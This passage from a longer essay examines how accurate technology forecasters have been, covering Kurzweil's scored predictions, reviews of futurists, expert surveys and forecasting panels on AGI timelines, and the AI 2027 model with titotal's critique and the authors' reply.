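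The score also depends on how one divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true. The passage is half right if it counts as two predictions, but wrong if it counts as one. If each prediction has three independent parts, and each part has an even chance of being true, then on average half of the parts will come true but only one in eight of the whole predictions will.

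Many of the predictions are also correlated. As a commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* pointed out, a person could turn the continuation of Moore's law into separate predictions about laptops, supercomputers and software, and be counted right three times for one insight. So the 172 statements provide much less evidence than 172 unrelated forecasts would.

Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did worse. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, the volunteers rated 12 per cent true, 12 per cent weakly true, 10 per cent undecidable, 15 per cent weakly false and 52 per cent false. They were unanimous on only five statements, which they rated false. Most of these concerned virtual reality and simulated touch. Kurzweil had expected telephone calls to include three-dimensional images so convincing that you might not know whether the other person was in the room.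 He did better in predicting that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption and still worry about privacy, because databases would record almost everything they did.

Kurzweil also predicted that most meetings and most teaching would take place remotely. That was false in 2019 and true for a while in 2020 because of the pandemic. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* told volunteers to ignore Covid-19, which seems right, because Kurzweil had misjudged what people would want. Video calls had been good enough for years, as he had foreseen, but people had mostly preferred to meet in person.

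Some readers think that Kurzweil describes the future correctly but puts it too early, and that much of what he expected by 2009 had arrived by 2019. Nobody has scored this claim in the same way. If it is true, either everything happens ten years later than he says or everything takes twice as long, since both would make a ten-year forecast take twenty years. In 2002 he predicted the singularity for 2045. A ten-year delay would move that date to 2055, and doubling the time from 2002 would move it to 2088.

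### A thousand dollars' worth of computing

One of Kurzweil's forecasts is precise enough to check against computer prices. In his exchange with More, he predicted that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second around 2023. He calculated the speed by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection.

Kurzweil didn't say what kind of calculation he meant, and the size of his error depends heavily on it. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019), a blog post, tests an earlier version of the claim, that a computer costing about $6,000 in 2019 money would reach the same speed. It uses an Apple iMac Pro for comparison, which runs at about 3 billion clock ticks a second and, in a well-equipped model costing over $10,000, performs 11 trillion arithmetic operations a second. The prediction was almost seven million times too high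 if we count clock ticks and about 1,800 times too high if we count arithmetic operations, even before allowing for the better model's higher price.

For 2023, a generous choice is Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, the fastest consumer graphics card then on sale, with a list price of $1,599. The table uses the manufacturer's peak speeds and counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations. Numbers with fewer bits are less precise, but often precise enough to run a neural network.

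| Operation counted | Operations per second per $1,000 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit arithmetic | 5.2 × 10^13 | 390-fold |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 4.1 × 10^14 | 48-fold |
| 4-bit arithmetic | 8.3 × 10^14 | 24-fold |

The forecast failed by every measure, and the real shortfall is larger because the card also needs a computer, which adds to the price. Kurzweil correctly predicted that computing power per dollar would rise, but he overestimated the rate. His formula gives about 8 billion calculations per second for $1,000 in 2002. That number had to double about once a year to reach his target on time. By the 32-bit measure, it doubled about every twenty months and fell short of the target by a factor of 390.

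Epoch AI estimated in 2022 that the computing power a dollar buys in graphics cards doubles about every two and a half years, rather than every year as Kurzweil expected. The slower growth increases both the shortfall and the time needed to close it. With yearly doubling, a 390-fold shortfall would have made his forecast less than nine years late. At Epoch AI's rate, $1,000 would buy the computing power he predicted in about 2044 by the 32-bit measure, or in 2037 by the 8-bit one.

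Moravec's forecast used a lower threshold and was much more accurate. In 1998 he put the brain's capacity at about 100 trillion instructions per second, one two-hundredth of Kurzweil's figure, and expected cheap machines to match it in the 2020s. An instruction isn't quite the same as an arithmetic operation, but the RTX 4090 comes within a factor of two of his figure per $1,000. So whether computers had matched the brain by 2023 depends mainly on which estimate of its capacity we use.

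### Two reviews of the futurists

Kurzweil is a single, unusually bold forecaster. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Holden Karnofsky asked how a more ordinary group had done. Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had been arguing that AI could make this the most important century in history, and people often objected that nobody can see that far ahead.

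Karnofsky commissioned the research firm Arb to score predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they thought hard about technology but were famous for their stories, so their fame didn't depend on having been right. Arb went through about a third of their non-fiction and marked each prediction as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. Karnofsky kept only the predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead. Of those that weren't ambiguous, Asimov got 44 per cent right, Clarke 47 per cent and Heinlein 32 per cent.

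Arb also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for a prescient prediction with no trend to go on. Of the predictions rated 4 or 5, Asimov got 10 out of 21 right, Clarke 14 out of 24 and Heinlein 1 out of 17. Asimov correctly predicted in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use the screens of their telephones to study documents and read books. He wrongly predicted that cars would float a foot or two above the road.

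Arb's counts can be split to compare predictions about what technology would be able to do with predictions about its effects on the economy or culture.

| Writer | Right about technology | Right about its effects |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 | 12 of 37 |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 | 44 of 110 |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 | 5 of 26 |

All three were right more often about technology (about 51 per cent of the time, combined) than about its effects (35 per cent). The samples are small for two of them, and the predictions about effects may simply have been bolder. But the result agrees with *Futurism's Track Record*, a forum post based on wide reading rather than a systematic count. It describes past futurists as fairly good at judging what would become feasible, too optimistic about when, and poor at foreseeing the social consequences.

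Dan Luu (2022), a programmer and essayist, was much less impressed by futurists. He took Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions that were old enough to check. Several had been too vague to score. Of the others, he gave Patrick Dixon 10 per cent for accuracy, Kurzweil 7 per cent and the physicist Michio Kaku 3 per cent. He called his grading generous because he gave credit when a prediction came true for reasons the futurist hadn't foreseen.

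Luu blames their method, which he says was to apply one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, to subjects they understood only superficially. Dixon correctly predicted that telephone lines would become cheap and concluded that homes would have many of them, although he also expected mobile phones to spread. Futurists writing around 2000 extrapolated the trend in computer speed when, Luu recalls, undergraduates were already learning why it would soon break. He thinks a good forecast for 2022 would have given a range of outcomes, with a lot of weight on much slower progress. Luu also complains that Kurzweil postpones his predicted dates without changing his method. In 2001 Kurzweil expected that by 2011 people's remaining life expectancy would be growing by more than a year every year, and by 2016 he had moved the date to 2029.

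For contrast, Luu graded some people he remembered as good forecasters, though he admits that choosing them from memory could bias the comparison. The programmer Steve Yegge scored 50 per cent. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100 per cent, mostly by betting against other people's extreme claims. A hit rate means little by itself, because anyone can get close to 100 per cent by predicting that unlikely things won't happen.

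The two reviews overlap less than their conclusions suggest, because they cover different people. A list of famous futurists will include many who became famous for startling claims. Kurzweil is the only person whose scores we can compare. Armstrong's volunteers gave him 42 per cent for his 2009 predictions and 24 per cent for those for 2019, while Luu gave him 7 per cent. Luu graded a different set of predictions, taken from a Wikipedia list that Kurzweil's associate Peter Diamandis had cited as proof of 86 per cent accuracy. The scores also depend on the grading standard. If we count only statements that the volunteers rated fully true, the 24 per cent for 2019 drops to 12.

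The reviewers also wanted different things from a forecast. Karnofsky thinks it is enough for bold claims about the distant future to come true fairly often, because even a moderate chance that AI will transform the world would make it worth preparing for. *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, a forum summary of Luu's essay, reports that he treats the poor record as evidence against present attempts at long-range prediction. A hit rate of 40 per cent could support either view, since it is high enough to justify taking a warning seriously but too low to justify planning one's life around a predicted date such as 2045.

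### Professional forecasters

Karnofsky expects people who do careful research to beat writers guessing off the cuff. There is some evidence from professionals, and it is mixed.

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, of the Hudson Institute, published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright reported that a panel had judged about 45 per cent of these forecasts accurate. The share was about 80 per cent for computers and communications, and below half in every other field.

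Luke Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, called Kahn and Wiener's book one of the most respected products of professional futurism. But he reads their "very likely" as a probability of 90 to 95 per cent, which makes them grossly overconfident. A reader who assigned 90 per cent to every item would have had a Brier score of 0.45, worse than the 0.25 from assigning 50 per cent to each. Karnofsky reasonably answers that a forecaster can have interesting ideas that come true nearly half the time and still be foolishly sure of them.

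In 2018, Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti found a more encouraging record. They asked experts to use published information to judge forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020. Overall accuracy was quite high, and forecasts about gathering and processing information did significantly better than forecasts about physical effects, such as new weapons and vehicles. The forecasts in *The Year 2000* followed the same pattern, and a commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* noted that Kurzweil's predictions about software also held up better than those about hardware and biology.

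There are at least two explanations for this. Computing may be easier to forecast because its costs fall so steadily. Or optimists may have scored well in computing because that field happened to boom, in which case the same optimism will do badly in fields that don't. A few decades of history aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Carie Mullins and her colleagues have done several retrospective studies of technology forecasts. In a 2013 paper with Shannon Fye and others, they compared nine features of a forecast and found that only the method and the time horizon had a significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts with shorter horizons were more accurate, and quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones. But forecasts from experts did best when they looked only at whether the event had happened at all, so they concluded that experts are best at predicting whether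 something will happen and quantitative methods at predicting when. This partly supports Kurzweil's habit of taking dates from curves, though the dates will still be wrong if the curves have the wrong slope.

For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of probability forecasts about politics from 284 experts and found that simple extrapolation was more accurate. He later wrote that the experts' accuracy had declined towards chance by about five years out.

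In 2023 Tetlock and three colleagues examined an easier set of forecasts, made in 1988 and 1997. The forecasters had estimated the chances that countries would acquire nuclear weapons, or that their borders would move, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Such changes are rare, so almost anyone can be accurate by saying "probably not", as with Lorenz's ice age. Tetlock and his colleagues therefore asked whether specialists did better than people whose expertise lay elsewhere.

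Specialists had an advantage in forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes to borders, and accuracy also fell faster with distance into the future on borders. A country needs reactors or enrichment plants, trained engineers and years of work to build a bomb, so a specialist can see much of the process under way. A border may move because a government collapses in a few weeks. This explanation is only a guess, and two topics are too few to establish it, but it would fit the other records. Forecasters have kept some skill over decades when the outcome builds up slowly from something they can already observe, and lost it when the outcome depends on a sudden decision or on what people turn out to want.

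The arrival of a superhuman machine depends partly on chips and data centres, which take years to build and are easy to count. It may also depend on an idea nobody has had yet, which could come at any time, and a government could restrict the work within a week.

### Why the record is hard to read

Muehlhauser looked for more long-range forecasts to score and reported in 2019 that it was difficult to learn much from them. Most were too imprecise to judge. Even the three clear writers Arb studied left most of their predictions undated, and Arb usually had to fill in that author's average time horizon. For these predictions, Arb could judge whether something happened but not whether it happened on time.

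Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so we usually can't measure their calibration. Muehlhauser had to guess what Kahn and Wiener meant by "very likely", and his verdict on them depends on that guess. If they had meant 60 per cent, their Brier score would have been 0.27, only slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by giving every forecast a 50 per cent chance.

Karnofsky mentions two further studies, with accuracy rates of 76 and 37 per cent, but says that it's hard to interpret either number without knowing how difficult the predictions were. Difficulty is hard to judge afterwards because we know what happened. For example, a telephone with a screen for reading documents seems like an obvious prediction now. The most convincing baseline would be a second set of forecasts on the same questions, made at the same time by people using a simple rule, but hardly anyone collected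 one.

The forecasts that people still quote are not a fair sample of the ones people made. Books and lectures repeat an author's successful predictions, while the failures stay in old magazines. Luu points out that a futurist who makes 500 predictions with an accuracy of 4 per cent still has twenty correct ones to cite. The same selection happens across forecasters. If a thousand writers each name a different year for the first superhuman machine, one of them may well be exactly right by chance, and her method will probably get a lot of attention.

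## What forecasters say now, and how far they disagree

Surveys avoid much of this selection because the organisers decide whom to ask before anyone knows who is right, and then report all the answers. AI Impacts, which runs the best-known surveys of AI researchers, has asked them for dates four times since 2016 and published its latest results in September 2026.

### Every task and every occupation

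Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts sent the latest survey in December 2024 to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals the year before. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. The answers were 21 months old when they appeared.

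The sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less of their research, and this underrepresentation may make the forecast dates later. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the companies.

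The main question is about high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents must assume that science continues without major disruption, and estimate when such machines will be feasible, not when people will use them. They gave a 50 per cent chance that this would happen by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2059 in 2022, by 2047 in 2023 and by 2042 in 2024.

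For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts asked some people for the years by which the chance would reach certain levels, and others for the chance by certain years. Both sets of answers should give the same curve, but the answers of people given fixed years tend to imply later dates. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers, averages the curves, and reports the year in which the average crosses 50 per cent, which may be a year that nobody named.

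Wording the question differently has a far larger effect. AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Asking when machines could do every occupation, rather than every task, moves the forecast date 56 years later, about three times as far as the date has moved since 2016. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later. Small samples can't explain the gap, since 2,778 researchers took part in the 2023 survey, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of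 such forecasts, suggests that automating all labour also requires businesses to adopt the machines. But AI Impacts asked when occupations could be automated, not when employers would automate them. AI Impacts says it doesn't know the reason for the gap, but people who get the occupation question are first asked to estimate dates for several particular jobs, which may remind them of hard cases that the phrase "every task" does not.

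On Metaculus, a site where anyone can post and revise forecasts, the median forecast in 2020 put the first general AI system about fifty years away. By the end of 2024 the median date was 2031. In July 2026 it was slightly later, October 2032, although AI had improved quickly in the meantime. To count as general, a system must do several things, including assembling a model car from its instructions. The median for a separate question about a "weakly general" system, which needs no robot, was August 2028.

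### An 80 per cent chance, then a date

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* uses a demanding definition of AGI. The system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as a person doing the same work.

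The institute asked how likely most of the panel were to agree before 2100 that such a system existed. The median expert said 80 per cent. If it happened, the median expert expected it by 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80 per cent, and their median year was 2047.

It is easy to misread 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. It applies only if AGI arrives this century, so the overall chance by 2050 is 80 per cent of 50 per cent, or 40 per cent. To reach an overall chance of 50 per cent, we need the year by which the conditional chance is 62.5 per cent. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, which puts it at about 2057. (This treats medians of separate answers as if one person had given them all.)

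AI Impacts' respondents gave 2042 for machines that can do every task, including physical ones. That should be harder than the institute's AGI, yet their date is about fifteen years earlier than the panel's. They also answered more than a year before the panel did, when AI was less advanced. The two groups contain different people and answered different questions, and nobody has worked out how much each difference contributes to the gap.

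The Forecasting Research Institute has misreported one of its own results because of how it had worded the question. In 2025 it asked panelists what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI progress had most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23 per cent, and the institute reported this as the probability of rapid progress. It corrected the report after readers objected, according to a discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate could still have answered 23 per cent if she expected many of her colleagues to see it differently.

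The panel also forecasts how much AI will change society by 2040, on a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised. Experts gave a 35 per cent chance that AI will matter about as much as electricity, 24 per cent that it will matter as much as agriculture, and 11 per cent that it will matter as much as the rise of humans, the level closest to a singularity. They also gave AGI about a 20 per cent chance by 2039, so many of them apparently think AGI could arrive without transforming everything at once.

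*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two, which is three times the earlier pace. Experts on AI forecasting put the chance at 20 per cent and superforecasters at 8 per cent. METR's estimate for Anthropic in autumn 2026 is 1.9 times the earlier pace, nearly halfway from that pace to the tripled one.

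### Forecasts that have come due

We can't check a forecast for 2050 yet, but many of the same people also made short-range forecasts. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters made and debated forecasts for four months in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). One question was about AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a standard AI systems reached in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Their squared errors were 0.95 and 0.84, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50 per cent.

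The spring 2026 panel was overtaken even faster. It forecast METR's time horizon at 80 per cent success, which stood at an hour and a half when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR gave Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. (Naam's figure for that model, about 4 hours, is already past the forecast.)

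The panel's answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. Going from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 in December implies a doubling every seven months. But the median expert didn't expect 8 hours until 2030, so each doubling after 2026 would take about three years. Superforecasters expected 8 hours in 2028. At the four-month doubling time found in later analyses of METR's data, a model would have reached 8 hours by autumn 2026.

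Benjamin Todd, a panel member who writes about AI, scored eighteen months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. In August 2025 he had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40 per cent a year early and 94 per cent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

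According to Todd, the median researcher in the December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with Claude. Inc. Russia reports that the proof passed the main technical checks within a week, but that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, has not officially recognised it. The proof was written in a language that computers can check, and Zvi's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic has since shortened it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If the proof stands, the median forecast was about 28 years too late.

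Leaders of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic about how fast AI would progress, and Todd thinks their "six months" was best read as six to eighteen. Most forecasters misjudged what AI would be able to do by now, but they correctly expected that it would not yet have a large effect on economic growth or employment.

How much these errors should change the long-range dates depends on what kind of error we think they were. Todd had expected a FrontierMath score of 97 per cent in 2030, and AI came close about four years early. If AGI is also four years closer than experts think, it arrives in 2046 instead of 2050. But AI also made in thirteen months the progress he had expected to take about five years. If everything is moving four or five times as fast as experts think, the 24 years from 2026 to 2050 shrink to five or six, and AGI arrives in about 2031.

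There are good reasons not to apply the larger correction. Once models reach a test's level of difficulty, their scores on it rise much faster than their general ability, and mathematics has answers that a computer can check. The institute's definition of AGI requires success in every non-physical occupation, so the date depends on the occupation where progress is slowest. The misses are also correlated, as Kurzweil's predictions were, because anyone who didn't expect progress to stay as fast as it had been since 2024 would have been wrong about mathematics, programming and revenue together.

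The superforecasters, who had been the most sceptical, seem to have learned from their errors. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026 they raised the impact they expected by 0.39 on Silver's ten-level scale, while experts raised theirs by 0.20. The superforecasters' median date for AGI is now three years earlier than the experts'.

### How AI 2027 got its date

Unlike survey respondents, forecasters who build a model have to explain why their date should be right. The best-known recent model-based forecast is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It is a month-by-month scenario in which AI companies develop a superhuman coder in March 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year. A superhuman coder can do any programming task that an AI company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

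The researchers used two methods to forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. In the simpler one, they projected forward METR's time horizon at 80 per cent success, which was 15 minutes in early 2025 and which they estimated was doubling every four and a half months. Eli Lifland chose ten years of human work as the horizon a superhuman coder would need, and his colleague Nikola Jurkovic chose six weeks. They gave roughly equal weight to a steady doubling time and to one that shrinks by 10 per cent with each doubling, and a little weight to slower growth. They then moved the dates earlier to account for AI speeding up research. They ran the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain quantities, which produced a range of dates.

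They preferred to estimate when AI would master RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, and then add estimates of how long it would take to get from there to doing real work at a company.

*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* quotes a footnote in which the AI 2027 forecasters call 2027 roughly their most likely year and say their medians were later. Someone who gives 2027 a 20 per cent chance, and every other year less, considers 2027 the most likely year but still thinks it will probably be wrong. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said they had tried to make the main points the most likely ones and then filled in details they knew to be unlikely. A story with ten independent details, each 70 per cent likely to be right, has less than a 3 per cent chance of being right on all ten.

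### Infinitely many doublings in 45 months

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, went through the code. titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, objected most strongly to the shrinking doubling time. If the first doubling takes a time T, and each one takes 10 per cent less time than the last, then all of them together take

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T/(1 − 0.9) = 10T

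The sum contains infinitely many doublings, but together they take ten times as long as the first. With T at 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, near the end of 2028. This is a finite-time singularity like those in the fits to population and wealth, here with an ε of about 0.15.

The formula doesn't include the starting level, so an AI that could only do tasks lasting a nanosecond would reach infinite task length in the same 45 months if its first doubling also took 4.5 months. The table shows how little the start and the target matter on such a curve, even without counting any effect of AI speeding up research.

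| Growth in time horizon | Doublings needed | Time if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Time if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to six weeks of work | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes to ten years of work | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| One nanosecond to ten years of work | 56 | 252 months | 45 months |

Lifland and Jurkovic disagreed by a factor of about 80 about the target for a superhuman coder. If every doubling took the same time, their dates would be more than two years apart, but if each doubling takes less time than the last, they are only eight months apart. Assuming faster and faster doublings therefore makes forecasters appear to agree when they have very different ideas of what a superhuman coder needs.

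The rate at which doubling times shrink matters far more. If each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last, the projection reaches infinity after 45 months. At 5 per cent it takes 90 months, and at 15 per cent it takes 30. The original model fixed the rate at 10 per cent, with no range around it.

METR's data weren't enough to determine the figure either. titotal fitted two curves to the eleven data points then available, each with three adjustable numbers, and both fitted closely. One gave an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other gave a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story, and their dates for the arrival of the superhuman coder ranged from mid-2026 to never. Only the most aggressive of these curves have turned out wrong so far.

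titotal also found mistakes in the rest of the work. The model implied that AI research in 2025 was already 66 per cent faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic himself put the gain from AI at 3 to 30 per cent. In the preferred method, the researchers had fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the program ignored it and used dates that they had typed in. A widely shared graph of the forecast didn't come from the model at all.

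### The reply

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts several of these points and rejects the main one. Lifland and his colleagues paid titotal $500 for finding errors, but they think they should have given the shrinking doubling time more weight, not less.

They argue first from the definition of a time horizon. A machine that is better than people at tasks of every length will succeed at least 80 per cent of the time however long the task is, so its time horizon is infinite. If developers can build such a machine with a finite amount of computation, the horizon has to reach infinity at some finite point, which no exponential curve does. They also argue that long tasks have more in common with one another than short ones do. Getting from 1,000 years of work to 2,000 mostly requires better planning and error-spotting, which help with all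 long tasks, whereas getting from one minute to two requires many separate pieces of knowledge.

They also have a good answer to the nanosecond example. If doubling gets easier as AI becomes more capable, a much weaker AI must have a much longer doubling time. Under the 10 per cent rule, run backwards from 15 minutes, an AI with a horizon of one nanosecond would need almost 25 years for its first doubling and about 240 years to reach 15 minutes. The starting level seemed irrelevant only because titotal changed it without changing the doubling time.

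The reply makes the curve coherent but not precise. If such machines are possible, the definition implies that the horizon must eventually shoot up, but it doesn't show when the doublings start to get faster or by how much. Lifland compared the difficulty of different doublings, drawing on his own experience of programming. Comparing tasks of hours with tasks of weeks implied that each doubling takes about 7 per cent less time than the one before, and comparing weeks with years implied 30 per cent. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 64 months at the first rate and after 15 months at the second.

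The end of the curve is also hard to believe. On the original settings, the horizon would grow from 1,000 years of work to 10,000 in about five weeks, even without AI helping with research. Developers would have to achieve a tenfold improvement in less time than it usually takes to train a large model.

On the simpler method, Lifland's median date for the superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029 after corrections to errors that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found, along with a few smaller fixes. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to 30 per cent. The forecast moved 27 months without any change in the evidence about AI, so it was never precise to within a year. But 30 per cent is still a serious possibility, which is what *AI 2027* was meant to show. The AI Futures Project says that if forecasters didn't use a flawed model, they would have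 only intuition, and that people deciding whether to go to law school have to assume something about AI either way.

### Grades and revisions

The forecasters have since graded their own scenario and found that 2025 had gone at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. But AI's contribution to research speed, on which the later chapters depend, was only 17 per cent of what they had predicted. By August 2026, according to Todd, they put the overall pace at 70 to 90 per cent. The scenario predicted that the leading company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, and Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. If the pace stays between 70 and 90 per cent, the superhuman coder that the scenario predicted for March 2027 will arrive between about May 2027 and January 2028.

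In August the group also changed its method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that nobody knew what time horizon an AI would need to automate programming, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, and used revenue as another check. Their dates became slightly earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave a 50 per cent chance that a superhuman AI researcher would exist before 2029. By their definition, one exists when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones.

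Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this would probably happen in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. Individual forecasters gave chances of 35 to 65 per cent that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

Their main reason was METR's report on Anthropic. If AI caused 80 per cent of the increase from 1 to 1.9, as METR guessed, then AI alone produced a speed-up of about 1.7 times. In Kokotajlo's August model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 per cent. When the group kept only the model's runs that matched the new figure, the median date was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

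The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all of them rely on data from one company, and several on its employees' or its own ratings. METR would not have been surprised if the total acceleration were only 1.3-fold. If AI caused a third of the 1.9-fold acceleration and higher spending caused the rest, AI's contribution would be 1.3-fold, not 1.7-fold. Keeping only the runs that match what happened is also a problem. If a model gave those events a very low probability, the model may be wrong, and then its few remaining runs are a poor guide. The group looked for a fault in the model but reached no firm conclusion. Naam draws the opposite lesson from his data on real work, which he says are falling further behind both *AI 2027* and METR's trend.

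### Width, spread and revision

The table lists the newest forecasts from each group.

| Forecaster | Event | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' respondents | Machines can do every task | December 2024 | 50% by 2042 |
| AI Impacts' respondents | Machines can do every occupation | December 2024 | 50% by 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AGI, by agreement of the panel | Spring 2026 | 40% by 2050 |
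| Metaculus | First general AI system | July 2026 | Median October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | November 2026 | Probably in 2027, without a slowdown |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | AGI | November 2026 | 65% before 2028 |

The width of a forecaster's own distribution shows how uncertain she thinks she is. Even assuming AGI arrives this century, the institute's median expert places the middle half of the probability between 2039 and 2065. That 26-year span is about as wide as Vinge's entire range.

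Forecasters can disagree widely even when each is confident. Inc. Russia reports that Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, raised his chance of AGI before 2028 from 50 to 65 per cent in late November. The median expert on the institute's panel put the chance at only about 20 per cent by 2039. Part of the gap comes from different definitions of AGI. Legg has used "minimal AGI" for a machine that can do the mental tasks people can typically do, while the institute requires AGI to beat nine professionals in ten.

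*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across all the panel's questions, about half of the variation in forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. If the same holds for the date of AGI, combining everyone's forecasts would widen the 26-year range by a factor of √2, to about 37 years. Resolving all the disagreements would narrow that wider range by less than a third, because each expert would still be unsure.

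How forecasts change over time is a separate test, which a group can pass even if its members disagree. A forecaster who expects to move her date earlier next year should move it now, so a well-calibrated forecaster's revisions shouldn't be predictable in direction. AI Impacts' date for high-level machine intelligence has moved earlier in every survey since the first. This is only weak evidence that researchers react too slowly, because it could happen by chance one time in eight and different people answered each survey. The largest revision, 12 years between 2022 and 2023, is also well within the uncertainty that the institute's experts now report.

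The AI Futures Project's revisions are smaller in years but larger relative to the time left. In August 2026 Kokotajlo's median was about 28 months away, and by November he expected the event at least a year sooner. Other forecasters have also changed direction. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how short forecasts became popular in early 2025, after the first reasoning models, lost favour later that year and returned in early 2026. Epoch AI's index rose at a nearly constant rate throughout, so most of that movement came from changes in how people interpreted progress rather than changes in its speed.

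## When trends bend: adoption, limits and deliberate delay

The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development, and AI Impacts tells its survey respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. These conditions matter because societies have slowed steep trends before. Birth rates fell even as von Foerster's curve projected an infinite population. More expected slow institutions to limit the effects of fast machines. Whether a forecaster can safely ignore such responses depends on how long they take and whether the trend recovers afterwards.

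### Electric motors and computers

Thomas Edison began selling electricity from a power station in Manhattan in 1882. By 1900 only 3 per cent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in factories, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* (Faster, Please!). The figures come from the economist Paul David, who thought the history of electricity explained why measured productivity was growing disappointingly slowly even though companies had been buying computers for decades.

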